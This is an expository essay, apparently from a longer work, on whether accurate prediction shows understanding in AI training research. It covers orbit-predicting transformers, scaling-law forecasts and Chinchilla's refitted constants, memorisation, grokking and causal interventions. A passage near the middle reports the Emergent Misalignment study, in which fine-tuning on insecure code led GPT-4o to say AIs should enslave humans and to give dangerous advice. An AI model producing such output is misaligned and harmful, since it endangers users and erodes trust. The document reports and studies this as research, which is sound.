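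A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by fine-tuning it on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of masses, velocities and relative positions. They reasoned that a network's assumptions affect how it generalises from a few examples, so one that represents these quantities should quickly learn anything that depends on them. But the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

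Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true values as examples, but its predictions were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the results. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. As a check, they applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true masses, velocities and positions, and the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

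Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb. They found something similar in networks that were trained on the board game Othello and almost always chose legal moves. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which was all its training required.

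The five formulas are weaker evidence than they first appear because they all came from the same fine-tuned network. The differences between them may partly reflect how unstable a formula search becomes when the predictions are bad. Vafa and colleagues also tried the force test on three commercial language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, and most of the results were poor. Those models had been trained on a great deal of physics text, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. A model can therefore fail the test because it didn't apply a law it had learned.

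Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a linear formula to predict the force from its activations. In 50 unfamiliar settings, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same formula applied to the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, allowing the network to discard information it would need elsewhere.

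This is a good objection to the test on our solar system. It applies less well to the larger test, where Vafa and colleagues used 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses and still didn't recover Newton's law. Being able to read the force from the activations also doesn't show that the network uses it to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues had already made this point, noting that many quantities may be readable in this way.

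Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the network failed to learn Newton's law and attribute the failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were adjacent. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could hardly work out distances. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, added some noise to make the networks robust, and varied how many past positions each network could see.

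| Past positions visible | How well a linear formula recovers the force (R²) | How well it recovers the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

R² is 1 for a perfect fit. The network represented forces, as Newton did, with two positions and ellipses, as Kepler did, with 100. It predicted the orbits better with 100, so choosing the more accurate predictor would have meant choosing the less Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues used a simplified set of orbits. They also used the same kind of linear reading as Internò and colleagues, so their results too show more clearly what the networks represent than what they use.

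The data in the original simulation did not favour Newton's laws over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' tiny pull on one another and calculated every orbit from Kepler's equation, so all the orbits were exact ellipses. A network that had learned only Kepler's laws could have predicted them perfectly. In Bayesian terms, Kepler's and Newton's laws gave the data the same probability, so even flawless predictions could not favour either. Data from a system in which two heavy planets pull each other off their ellipses would have distinguished the two sets of laws.

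These experiments show that near-perfect prediction is compatible with several accounts of what a network has learned, and that researchers need a different kind of test to choose between them. They leave open whether the network understood orbits in some other way.

### How to run the test

Judging a theory of training by its predictions takes three steps. The example uses OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, but the numbers are invented.

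1. **Register the prediction.** Before the run starts, the theory's supporters deposit a dated forecast with someone else, along with the analysis they plan to do and any similar forecasts they have already made. OpenAI might register a probability of 0.9 that the goblin rate will fall from 10% to below 4% in a model trained without the Nerdy reward but otherwise in the same way.

2. **Name the rivals.** People who favour other explanations give their own probabilities for the same result. Someone who thinks that the goblins came from the pretraining data might say 0.1, which makes the test worth running. If they also say 0.9, a different experiment would be more useful.

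3. **Test outside the fitted range.** The supporters make at least one forecast for conditions unlike those that suggested the theory. OpenAI worked out its explanation from the Nerdy personality, so it could predict what would happen if it rewarded a nautical style instead. If the explanation is right, sailors' words should turn up in ordinary answers too. A curve fitted to past goblin rates offers no forecast here. If the prediction fails, OpenAI may still be right about the goblins, but it can't claim to know in general how a rewarded style spreads.

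## Predicting the outcome of a training run

OpenAI only noticed that its models were mentioning goblins after it had trained them. Developers can, however, forecast the pretraining loss before a run begins, which Biderman and colleagues call the notable exception in a field that rarely makes predictions. Laboratories use the forecast to plan large runs and to spot problems early if the actual loss deviates from it.

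For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

### Extrapolating the loss from small models

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

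L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about 21%.

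Leaving out E makes the forecast much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and extrapolates to the 12-billion-parameter model. Without E, the predicted loss was 0.50 nats too low.

Developers forecast a model's loss by training many small models, finding the five constants that best fit their losses, and putting the planned N and D into the formula. They then compare the forecast with the loss of the finished model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the constants with a method that gives outliers little weight, and started the search from many points in case it got stuck on a poor fit.

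The formula can also help choose the model. Training takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. With a fixed C, a larger model has to see less data. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in N would save as much through the second term as the matching 1% decrease in D would cost through the third, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving this for N gives

N = G(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

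Hoffmann and colleagues used this formula and two other methods to predict that Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, was much too large for the amount of compute used to train it. They predicted that a model about a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much data, would do better. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. The prediction was bold because earlier work by Kaplan and others had implied that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data, and most large models of the time were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

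### One budget, two sets of constants

Chinchilla's success didn't show that the constants in the formula were right. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 of the runs from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
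| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

For Chinchilla itself, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the original constants give

L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921

and the new ones give

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

The two forecasts differ by about 0.05 nats, or less than 3%, but the gap grows at larger sizes. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.795 and the new ones 1.878. The first number is below 1.817, the value of E in the new fit, so if the new fit is right, no model of any size could reach it on that data.

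The advice about size differs much more. Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, for which the formula gives:

| | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| New constants | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues put the original ratio even higher, at about 70 tokens per parameter. Rounding alone can change it a lot. The original paper's text gives α as 0.34 and β as 0.28, and with those values the best model has 32 billion parameters and about 93 tokens per parameter. The new ratio is close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla based on their other two methods.

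Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that the fit had gone wrong because their software averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the software stopped searching too early. The same mistake made the fit look far too certain. The team had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

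An error this large in the best model size would have been hard to detect from the loss of one big model, because by the new constants the 40-billion-parameter model would have a loss only 0.003 nats higher than the 72-billion-parameter one. Many combinations of constants also fit the small runs about equally well, and the new estimate of B, 2085, has a standard error of 1293. A forecast of the loss can therefore be good even when the constants behind it are poorly known, though this becomes less true the further one extrapolates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) made various other changes to the original analysis and found that its practical advice still held.

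### How developers forecast loss now

Both sets of constants describe the data and methods of one laboratory in 2022, so they are unsuitable for forecasting a model today. Developers have to fit their own, and can make many mistakes in doing so. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, the training set-up and the fitting could change a paper's conclusions, and that many papers left out details needed to repeat the work.

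Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describe a more careful procedure. They make settings such as the learning rate explicit functions of the model's width and the compute budget, so that differences between large and small models don't come from one being better tuned. At each of several budgets, they train models of different sizes and find the best one, then fit a curve through only these best models. They consider this more stable than fitting all five constants at once.

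In 2026 Will Held and the Marin Community, an open research project, recorded a forecast of this kind before the training run. Their Delphi models follow a single recipe that determines all the training choices from a compute budget. The Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public description of one of these models, reports that the team predicted the loss of the largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, to within 0.2%. They based the forecast on runs that used 300 times less compute than that model's run. The team also trained with three random seeds at each of the two next-largest budgets, which gives some idea of how much of any prediction error is due to chance.

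Predicting a run's loss before training is a much stronger test than fitting a curve to finished runs. Scaling laws can also make such predictions outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and predicts the losses of five later models, which used up to 113 times as much compute as any in the fit. The largest error was 0.66%. However, the fit included only the best of several runs with different learning rates and seeds at each size and budget, so the law describes what a well-tuned run achieves, and an ordinary run could do worse.

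### Why a good fit isn't yet a theory

Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with the simple empirical laws of physics, such as Kepler's. A scaling law predicts the loss of a larger model, but α and β come from the fit, and the formula doesn't explain their values. A developer that changes the data generally has to train the small models again. Nguyen similarly complains that predictions in deep learning tend to hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity predicts how things fall on Earth and how the Moon orbits.

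A formula can also fit very well and still extrapolate badly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with a rival on a large public set of runs. Hoffmann's formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error was about three times as large on runs far outside the fitted range as on runs inside it. The rival roughly halved the error inside the range but barely reduced it far outside.

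Another reason for caution comes from forecasters that contain no theory of language at all. *Meta Models* (2026) tests several methods on the seven largest Delphi runs, using 81 smaller runs as data:

| Method | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, refitted | 0.149 |
| TabPFN alone | 0.053 |
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN, correcting the refitted formula | 0.009 |

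TabPFN is a general-purpose network that fills in missing values in tables. It was given the runs' settings but no information about why they matter, yet with the formula as a starting point it had the lowest average error. The comparison was made after the runs had finished, so unlike a registered forecast, it could have been influenced by the results. On the largest run, TabPFN's error was 0.032 nats, while the Delphi team had come within 0.2%, or 0.005 nats on a loss of 2.5. Still, as with the networks trained on orbits, the method with the lowest average error did not provide the best explanation.

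Deriving the exponents in advance would be better evidence of understanding. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states that no earlier theory could do this for any modern language model trained on natural text. It proposes a theory that can when the amount of data limits the model. The theory uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text.

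Roughly, the argument is that a model can only learn a correlation that stands out from random noise. Suppose correlations between tokens fade with distance n as n^−p. The noise in D tokens is about D^−½, so a model can learn correlations up to a distance of about D^(1/2p). If using context beyond n tokens would reduce the loss by an amount proportional to n^−q, the extra loss from limited data falls as D^(−q/2p). Anyone could calculate the exponent, q/2p, from the text without training a model. With p = 1 and q = 0.6, for example, it would be 0.3.

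Cagnetta and colleagues report that the theory closely matches models they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. The theory has no adjustable constants, so this match supports it more than if its constants had been fitted to the data. But it doesn't cover runs limited by model size, and nobody has shown that it works for the mixtures of web pages, code and synthetic text that developers use for their largest models.

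### From loss to abilities

Users care about what a model can do, which its loss predicts imperfectly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published results and found that benchmark scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or moved with no clear pattern. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

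Held and colleagues attribute much of this irregularity to how researchers ask the questions. They tested three formats on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When models had to give only the letter of an answer, they scored up to 82.0%, but scale explained just 28% of the variation in how much probability they gave the right answer. When models had to continue the question with the answer itself, without seeing the options, scale explained 68%, but the top score fell to 57.7%. When models saw the options and were scored on the letter together with the full text of each answer, scale explained 61% and the top score was 81.3%. So some irregular trends come from the question format, and a better format can remove them. This helps a forecaster only if someone has already found the better format, and Held and colleagues examined MMLU in much more detail than any other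 test.

Their forecast has two steps. A scaling law predicts the model's loss on the correct answers, and then an S-shaped curve, fitted to other models, converts that loss into a percentage of correct answers. Predicting the loss first is useful because small models can improve for a long time before their scores do. In the Delphi suite, the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly even below about 10²¹ FLOPs, where scores stay near chance. The Delphi team used this procedure to forecast scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

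The second step can magnify a small mistake. Take an invented four-option test on which

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 1)))

A model with a loss of 1.00 gets 62.5% right, and one with a loss of 0.95 gets 71.7%. An error of 0.05 nats in the predicted loss, which is the gap between the two forecasts for Chinchilla, therefore changes the predicted score by about nine points. At a loss of 1.5, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error would change the score by only 0.3 points. Forecasts are therefore least reliable when a developer would most want them, while a model is quickly acquiring the ability.

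Researchers have tried to avoid this problem in two ways. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) drops the intermediate step and fits benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. It reports that this extrapolates better than the two-step method. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the test easier for small models by giving them hints. Researchers can then fit a curve to the scores of models that would all score zero without hints, and extrapolate both to larger models and to no hints.

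Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use about 7,000 measurements of existing models to estimate the score that the best models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. This ceiling was mostly stable over time, so a developer could use older models to estimate what a new one might achieve. Mathematical reasoning was the exception, as later models kept exceeding the ceiling set by earlier ones. A forecast based on pretraining compute will miss improvements from better post-training methods.

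An average can also hide properties that matter to particular users. Held and colleagues measured how well their models predicted written English from different countries. Among models trained on one openly licensed collection, the smallest predicted Singaporean English slightly worse than Nigerian English. With 100 times as much compute, Singaporean English was about 2% behind American English and Nigerian English about 5% behind, so someone who tested only the smallest models would have misjudged which of the two would lag further. The gaps did follow fitted trends, though, and across ten varieties of English they closed faster for countries with more English speakers online. A developer could use such trends to forecast some kinds of bias, which is closer to what Biderman and colleagues want than a forecast of total loss.

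Developers may correctly forecast a model's benchmark score and still not know whether the model will be worth having. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

### Which data a model memorises

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted text. When Stella Biderman and others released the Pythia models in 2023, they predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it had seen late in training, because each later update changes the parameters and might overwrite what the model had learned from earlier text.

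Their first experiment didn't support the prediction. They gave the models the opening of each training passage and checked whether the models continued it exactly. The memorised passages were spread fairly evenly through training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used a more sensitive measure, comparing how a model's probabilities for a passage changed after it had trained on that passage with how they changed for passages it hadn't yet seen. By this measure, memorisation did depend on the order of the data, as well as on the learning rate, and larger models memorised more strongly and for longer.

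In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2026) then used this effect to test whether someone had secretly built a product on another developer's model. If models give higher probabilities to text from late in their training, the product should do so for passages from late in the original developer's shuffled data. A model trained independently should show no such pattern, because it was not trained on the data in that order. They found the pattern in most of the fine-tuned versions they tested of Pythia and OLMo, another open model family. This is stronger evidence than a repetition of the first experiment would have been, because the original prediction was not about tracing the origin of models.

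Biderman and colleagues present the episode as an example of good practice because the hypothesis came before the experiment and the researchers improved their methods after the null result. Supporters of a hypothesis can always blame a failed test on the method, but the later studies are convincing because they used different methods and reached the same answer.

How much a model memorises also depends on more than how late the text appears in training. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding by Duan and others that models absorb new text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. Earlier on, a model may not have learned enough about language to store a sentence efficiently. Repetition matters too. Work by Huang and others suggests that models rarely memorise a passage after a single exposure, and that many apparent cases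 are reconstructions of familiar templates. Nobody has yet combined capacity, skill, repetition and order in one theory that predicts how much a model will memorise.

Predicting which passages a model will memorise is harder still. In another study from 2023, Biderman and others tried to forecast this for a large Pythia model, given the full dataset and its order. They used smaller finished models and early checkpoints of the large model. The checkpoints worked better, but neither was good enough. The large model memorised most of what a smaller one had, but also many other passages. For a developer worried about leaking medical records, failing to predict those other passages is the more serious error. Biderman and colleagues say that the problem remains open, although several groups have worked on it since. Researchers can forecast trends across millions of passages much better than they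 can predict whether a model will memorise a particular one.

### Two effects predicted from a mechanism

Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes learn every training example quickly but do no better than chance on new ones. Then, after many more training steps in which nothing seems to happen, they suddenly get the new ones right as well. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

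Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, proposed that two circuits compete inside such a network. The first to form memorises the examples, and the second computes the answer by a general method. Weight decay favours whichever circuit gives confident answers with smaller parameters, so if the general circuit is more efficient in this sense, it eventually replaces the memorising one.

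Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs one unit per example and the general method needs 500 units for any number of examples. Memorising is then more efficient below 500 examples, the two are equally efficient at 500, and the general method is more efficient above 500.

Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects that nobody had reported, and then found both. A network that had already learned the general method should go back to memorising, and fail on new examples, if its training continued on far fewer examples. A network trained on close to the critical number of examples should generalise late and only partly.

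The first prediction is especially informative because the result was unlikely under a leading rival explanation, that grokking happens only because the general method is hard to find. If that were so, a network that had found the method would probably keep it, especially while training on examples it already gets right. The prediction also came from a mechanism, and extrapolating from earlier results would not have suggested it. However, the networks were tiny and the task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Training on ordinary text has no obvious equivalent of the two competing circuits.

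### A surprise from fine-tuning

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also began to say that AIs should enslave humans and to give dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50%.

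Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, since someone can write the same code to teach or to do harm.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The team reports that these researchers found the real results highly surprising. The survey was informal, but it was a better check than asking people afterwards, when many would have said they had expected the results. The people best placed to predict the outcome had the complete training data, all of it easy to read, and still didn't expect its effect.

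*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) later extended the effect to models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. We can now reasonably predict that training a model on one kind of harmful answer may make it misbehave more widely. Like "more data lowers the loss", this rule gives only the direction of the change, not how often a model trained on a particular dataset will misbehave.

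Researchers have begun trying to forecast the size of such changes before training. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery, to estimate how far a dataset would shift a model towards each trait. They compared the answers in the dataset with the model's own answers before training, and the difference predicted the shift fairly well. The method requires the model as well as the data, and someone has to name the trait first. A developer who thought to check for malice could have had a warning about the insecure code, but someone would have had to think of goblins to check for them.

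## What a successful intervention shows about a theory

A developer warned that a dataset will make a model more malicious still has to find out which change to the data would prevent it. Forecasts usually describe what will happen without intervention, and past correlations can't establish what an intervention would do.

The heated room shows why. Suppose that half of all days are cold, as if a fair coin decided. People wear jumpers on 90% of cold days and 10% of the others. The boiler runs on 80% of cold days and 20% of the others, and jumpers have no effect on it. Let Z stand for a cold day, X for jumpers and Y for the boiler running, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Of the days when people wear jumpers, 90% are cold, so

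P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The upright bar means "given that". On days without jumpers, the boiler runs only 26% of the time. Now suppose we make everyone wear a jumper every day, whatever the weather. Half of those days are cold, so

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "do" to mark a value that someone has set rather than observed.

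### The same records with different causes

Someone who kept a diary of jumpers and the boiler, but not the weather, couldn't work out what would happen if everyone were made to wear jumpers. In another house, the landlord might tend to turn on the heating when he sees people in jumpers, so that the boiler runs on 74% of jumper days and 26% of other days. The diary would look the same, but in that house, making everyone wear jumpers every day would make the boiler run on 74% of days. Even a very long diary couldn't show which explanation was right, because both give every entry the same probability.

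An experiment could quickly distinguish the two accounts. Suppose we make everyone wear jumpers on 20 days chosen at random, and the boiler runs on 10 of them. That result is about 14 times as probable if jumpers have no effect as if the landlord responds to them. By Bayes's rule, even odds between the two accounts would become about 14 to 1 in favour of jumpers having no effect.

Recording the weather helps too, but only if we know how it is causally related to jumpers and the boiler. Whether or not people wear jumpers, the boiler runs 80% of the time on cold days and 20% on other days. Averaging these rates correctly predicts, without any experiment, that the boiler would run 50% of the time if everyone wore jumpers. But the same diary would also fit a world in which jumpers make the weather cold and the cold starts the boiler. In that world, the boiler would run 74% of the time if everyone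 were made to wear jumpers. We reject this explanation because we already know, from sources other than the diary, that clothes don't change the weather. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) make the general point in *Causal Inference* that working out the consequences of an intervention takes assumptions that a study of associations doesn't need.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa et al., 2020) describes an imaginary treatment that would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75% if everyone received it. In the records, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover, because the patients the treatment would help never get it.

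### What counts as an intervention

Setting X by hand isn't always enough to show whether X causes Y. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and then moves a barometer's needle to match, the needle will still predict storms, even though it doesn't cause them. In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward therefore defined an intervention by four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out. Suppose we hold an ice cube against a thermostat's sensor to find out whether the reading (X) controls the boiler (Y).

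1. The intervention alone determines X. The ice has to fix the reading, however warm the room is.
2. The intervention doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Meltwater must not drip into the boiler's wiring.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by another route. If a timer can start the boiler, we must not reach for the ice whenever we hear the timer click.
4. The other causes of Y stay as they were. Nobody cuts off the fuel in the meantime.

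On this view, X causes Y if changing X in this way would change Y. The conditions don't require a person to make the change, so a draught that chills only the sensor would count as an intervention just as an ice cube would. The moon's gravity can therefore be a cause of the tides even though nobody can switch it off.

Tossing a coin to decide when to use the ice satisfies the third condition, but it doesn't solve the problem with the meltwater. Satisfying the third condition is one reason medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random.

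Critics object that the definition is circular, since every condition mentions causes. Woodward answers that we need to know how the ice affects the wiring, but we don't need to know in advance whether the reading controls the boiler. That seems right, and experiments would be pointless otherwise. But it also means that a successful intervention supports a theory only as far as we have reason to think the four conditions held.

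Intervening could also settle whether the networks that predicted orbits used the forces that researchers read from their activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) argues that such questions require interventions on the network itself. Researchers have to change the activations that seem to represent a quantity and check whether the output changes accordingly.

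### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward's idea also gives an account of explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different. With invented numbers, take a plant that grows according to the formula

height in centimetres = 10 + 2 × litres of water a week + 3 × spoonfuls of fertiliser

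A plant that gets 5 litres and 4 spoonfuls grows to 32 centimetres. The formula helps explain this height if the same plant would have reached about 34 centimetres with 6 litres. It doesn't have to be a law of nature or hold for every plant.

We can calculate the flagpole's height from its shadow, but interventions show that the height explains the shadow, not the reverse. Sawing a metre off the pole would shorten the shadow by 1.7 metres. Shining a lamp on the end of the shadow would also shorten it, but wouldn't change the pole's height.

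Some explanations are also deeper than others. Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth mainly by the range of changes under which a generalisation still holds. Galileo's law says that an object near the Earth's surface falls h = 4.9t² metres in t seconds. It holds if we change the height of the drop, provided that the height is small compared with the Earth's radius, but it fails on Mars. For short drops, Newton's laws give

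t = √(2hR²/GM)

where M is the planet's mass, R is its radius and G is the gravitational constant. Both formulas say that an object takes 3 seconds to fall 44.1 metres on Earth. For Mars, Newton's gives about 4.9 seconds, which is right, while Galileo's still gives 3. Newton's explanation is deeper because it includes the planet as something that could have been different. It also explains why Galileo's number is 4.9 on Earth.

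Depth is different from scope, which is how many things a generalisation covers. If we join Galileo's law to a law about gases, the result covers both falling objects and gases, but we learn nothing new about falling. Hitchcock and Woodward also give the example of the faint microwave radiation left over from the big bang. Its temperature is about 3 degrees above absolute zero throughout the universe, but this might not have been so if the early universe had been slightly different. Similarly, a formula that fits every laboratory's models may have little depth if all the laboratories make similar choices.

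A generalisation also has to hold under small changes. Suppose a doctored version of Galileo's law gives the right time for drops from 10, 20 and 30 metres but the wrong time for every height in between. Hitchcock and Woodward would say that it explains nothing.

The range of changes under which a generalisation holds probably doesn't measure how much we understand, though. In a run that uses gradient descent, the update rule holds whatever the data, architecture or reward, so by this measure it should be among the deepest generalisations about training. But it tells us hardly anything about goblins. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises a more general form of this problem. Early versions of Woodward's theory allow that biologists and psychologists give real explanations, but we apparently can't use them to show that these explanations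 are ever better than ones in terms of physics. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, defends a different measure, by which they are sometimes better. Imbert (2013) objects that adding irrelevant facts to an explanation can sometimes make it deeper in Woodward's sense.

Hitchcock and Woodward accept that depth can conflict with other virtues. A rough formula may predict a plant's height more accurately than a theory of how plants grow. It is still worth asking under which changes a claim about training would still hold, because a developer who relies on the claim is usually about to change something.

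### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate them with an invented disease. A quarter of patients have some natural resistance to it. A drug raises these patients' chance of survival from 70% to 100%, but lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with that symptom.

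| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, compared with 32% of those who didn't take it |
| Doing | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, compared with 40% if nobody did |
| Imagining | Of the patients who died without the drug, what share would have survived with it? | About 2% |

A health official who looked only at the first row might give the drug to everyone, with terrible results. The last row shows that the doctors were choosing their patients well. Of the patients who survived without the drug, about 90% would have died if they had taken it.

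Even a perfect trial may leave open what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. Suppose a trial finds that half of all patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or half of the patients may survive only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. If a patient took the drug and died, the first explanation implies that she would have died anyway, and the second implies that she would have lived without it. No trial can both give a patient the drug and withhold it from her. Developers of AI systems can make the equivalent comparison by repeating a training run with the same seed and data order and changing only one thing, as long as their software and hardware give repeatable results.

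Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, even complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered in almost every system with a finite number of variables and no causal loops. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. All the exceptions concern the step from doing to imagining, with none between seeing and doing. One is a system where X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, so experiments settle every question about what would have happened.

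The theorem doesn't prove that people need experiments to learn about causes, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it that way. We got the right answer from the diary that included the weather once we added that the cold makes people wear jumpers. That fact is already knowledge about doing, so this result is consistent with the theorem.

The theorem also allows partial answers. Even without the weather, the diary limits how often the boiler could run if everyone wore jumpers every day. On half of all days people would have worn them anyway, and the boiler runs on 74% of those, or 37% of all days. On the other half, the boiler might run every day or not at all, so the overall rate must lie between 37% and 87%.

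Pearl's levels don't fully match predicting, intervening and designing, because imagining is different from designing. Imagining, in Pearl's sense, means asking how a case that is already over would have turned out under other conditions. Designing depends mostly on knowing what various actions would do. Someone might know that aspirin cured yesterday's headache and have no idea how to design a painkiller. The theorem therefore doesn't show that designing is harder than intervening.

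### Using something as a tool

Intervening can also give us reason to believe that something exists. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes physicists who were looking for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They suspended a tiny ball of niobium and adjusted its charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that if people can spray electrons and positrons, these particles are real. He thought we might doubt that electrons exist while physicists only test hypotheses about them, but that the doubt becomes hard to maintain once physicists routinely build devices that use electrons to investigate something else.

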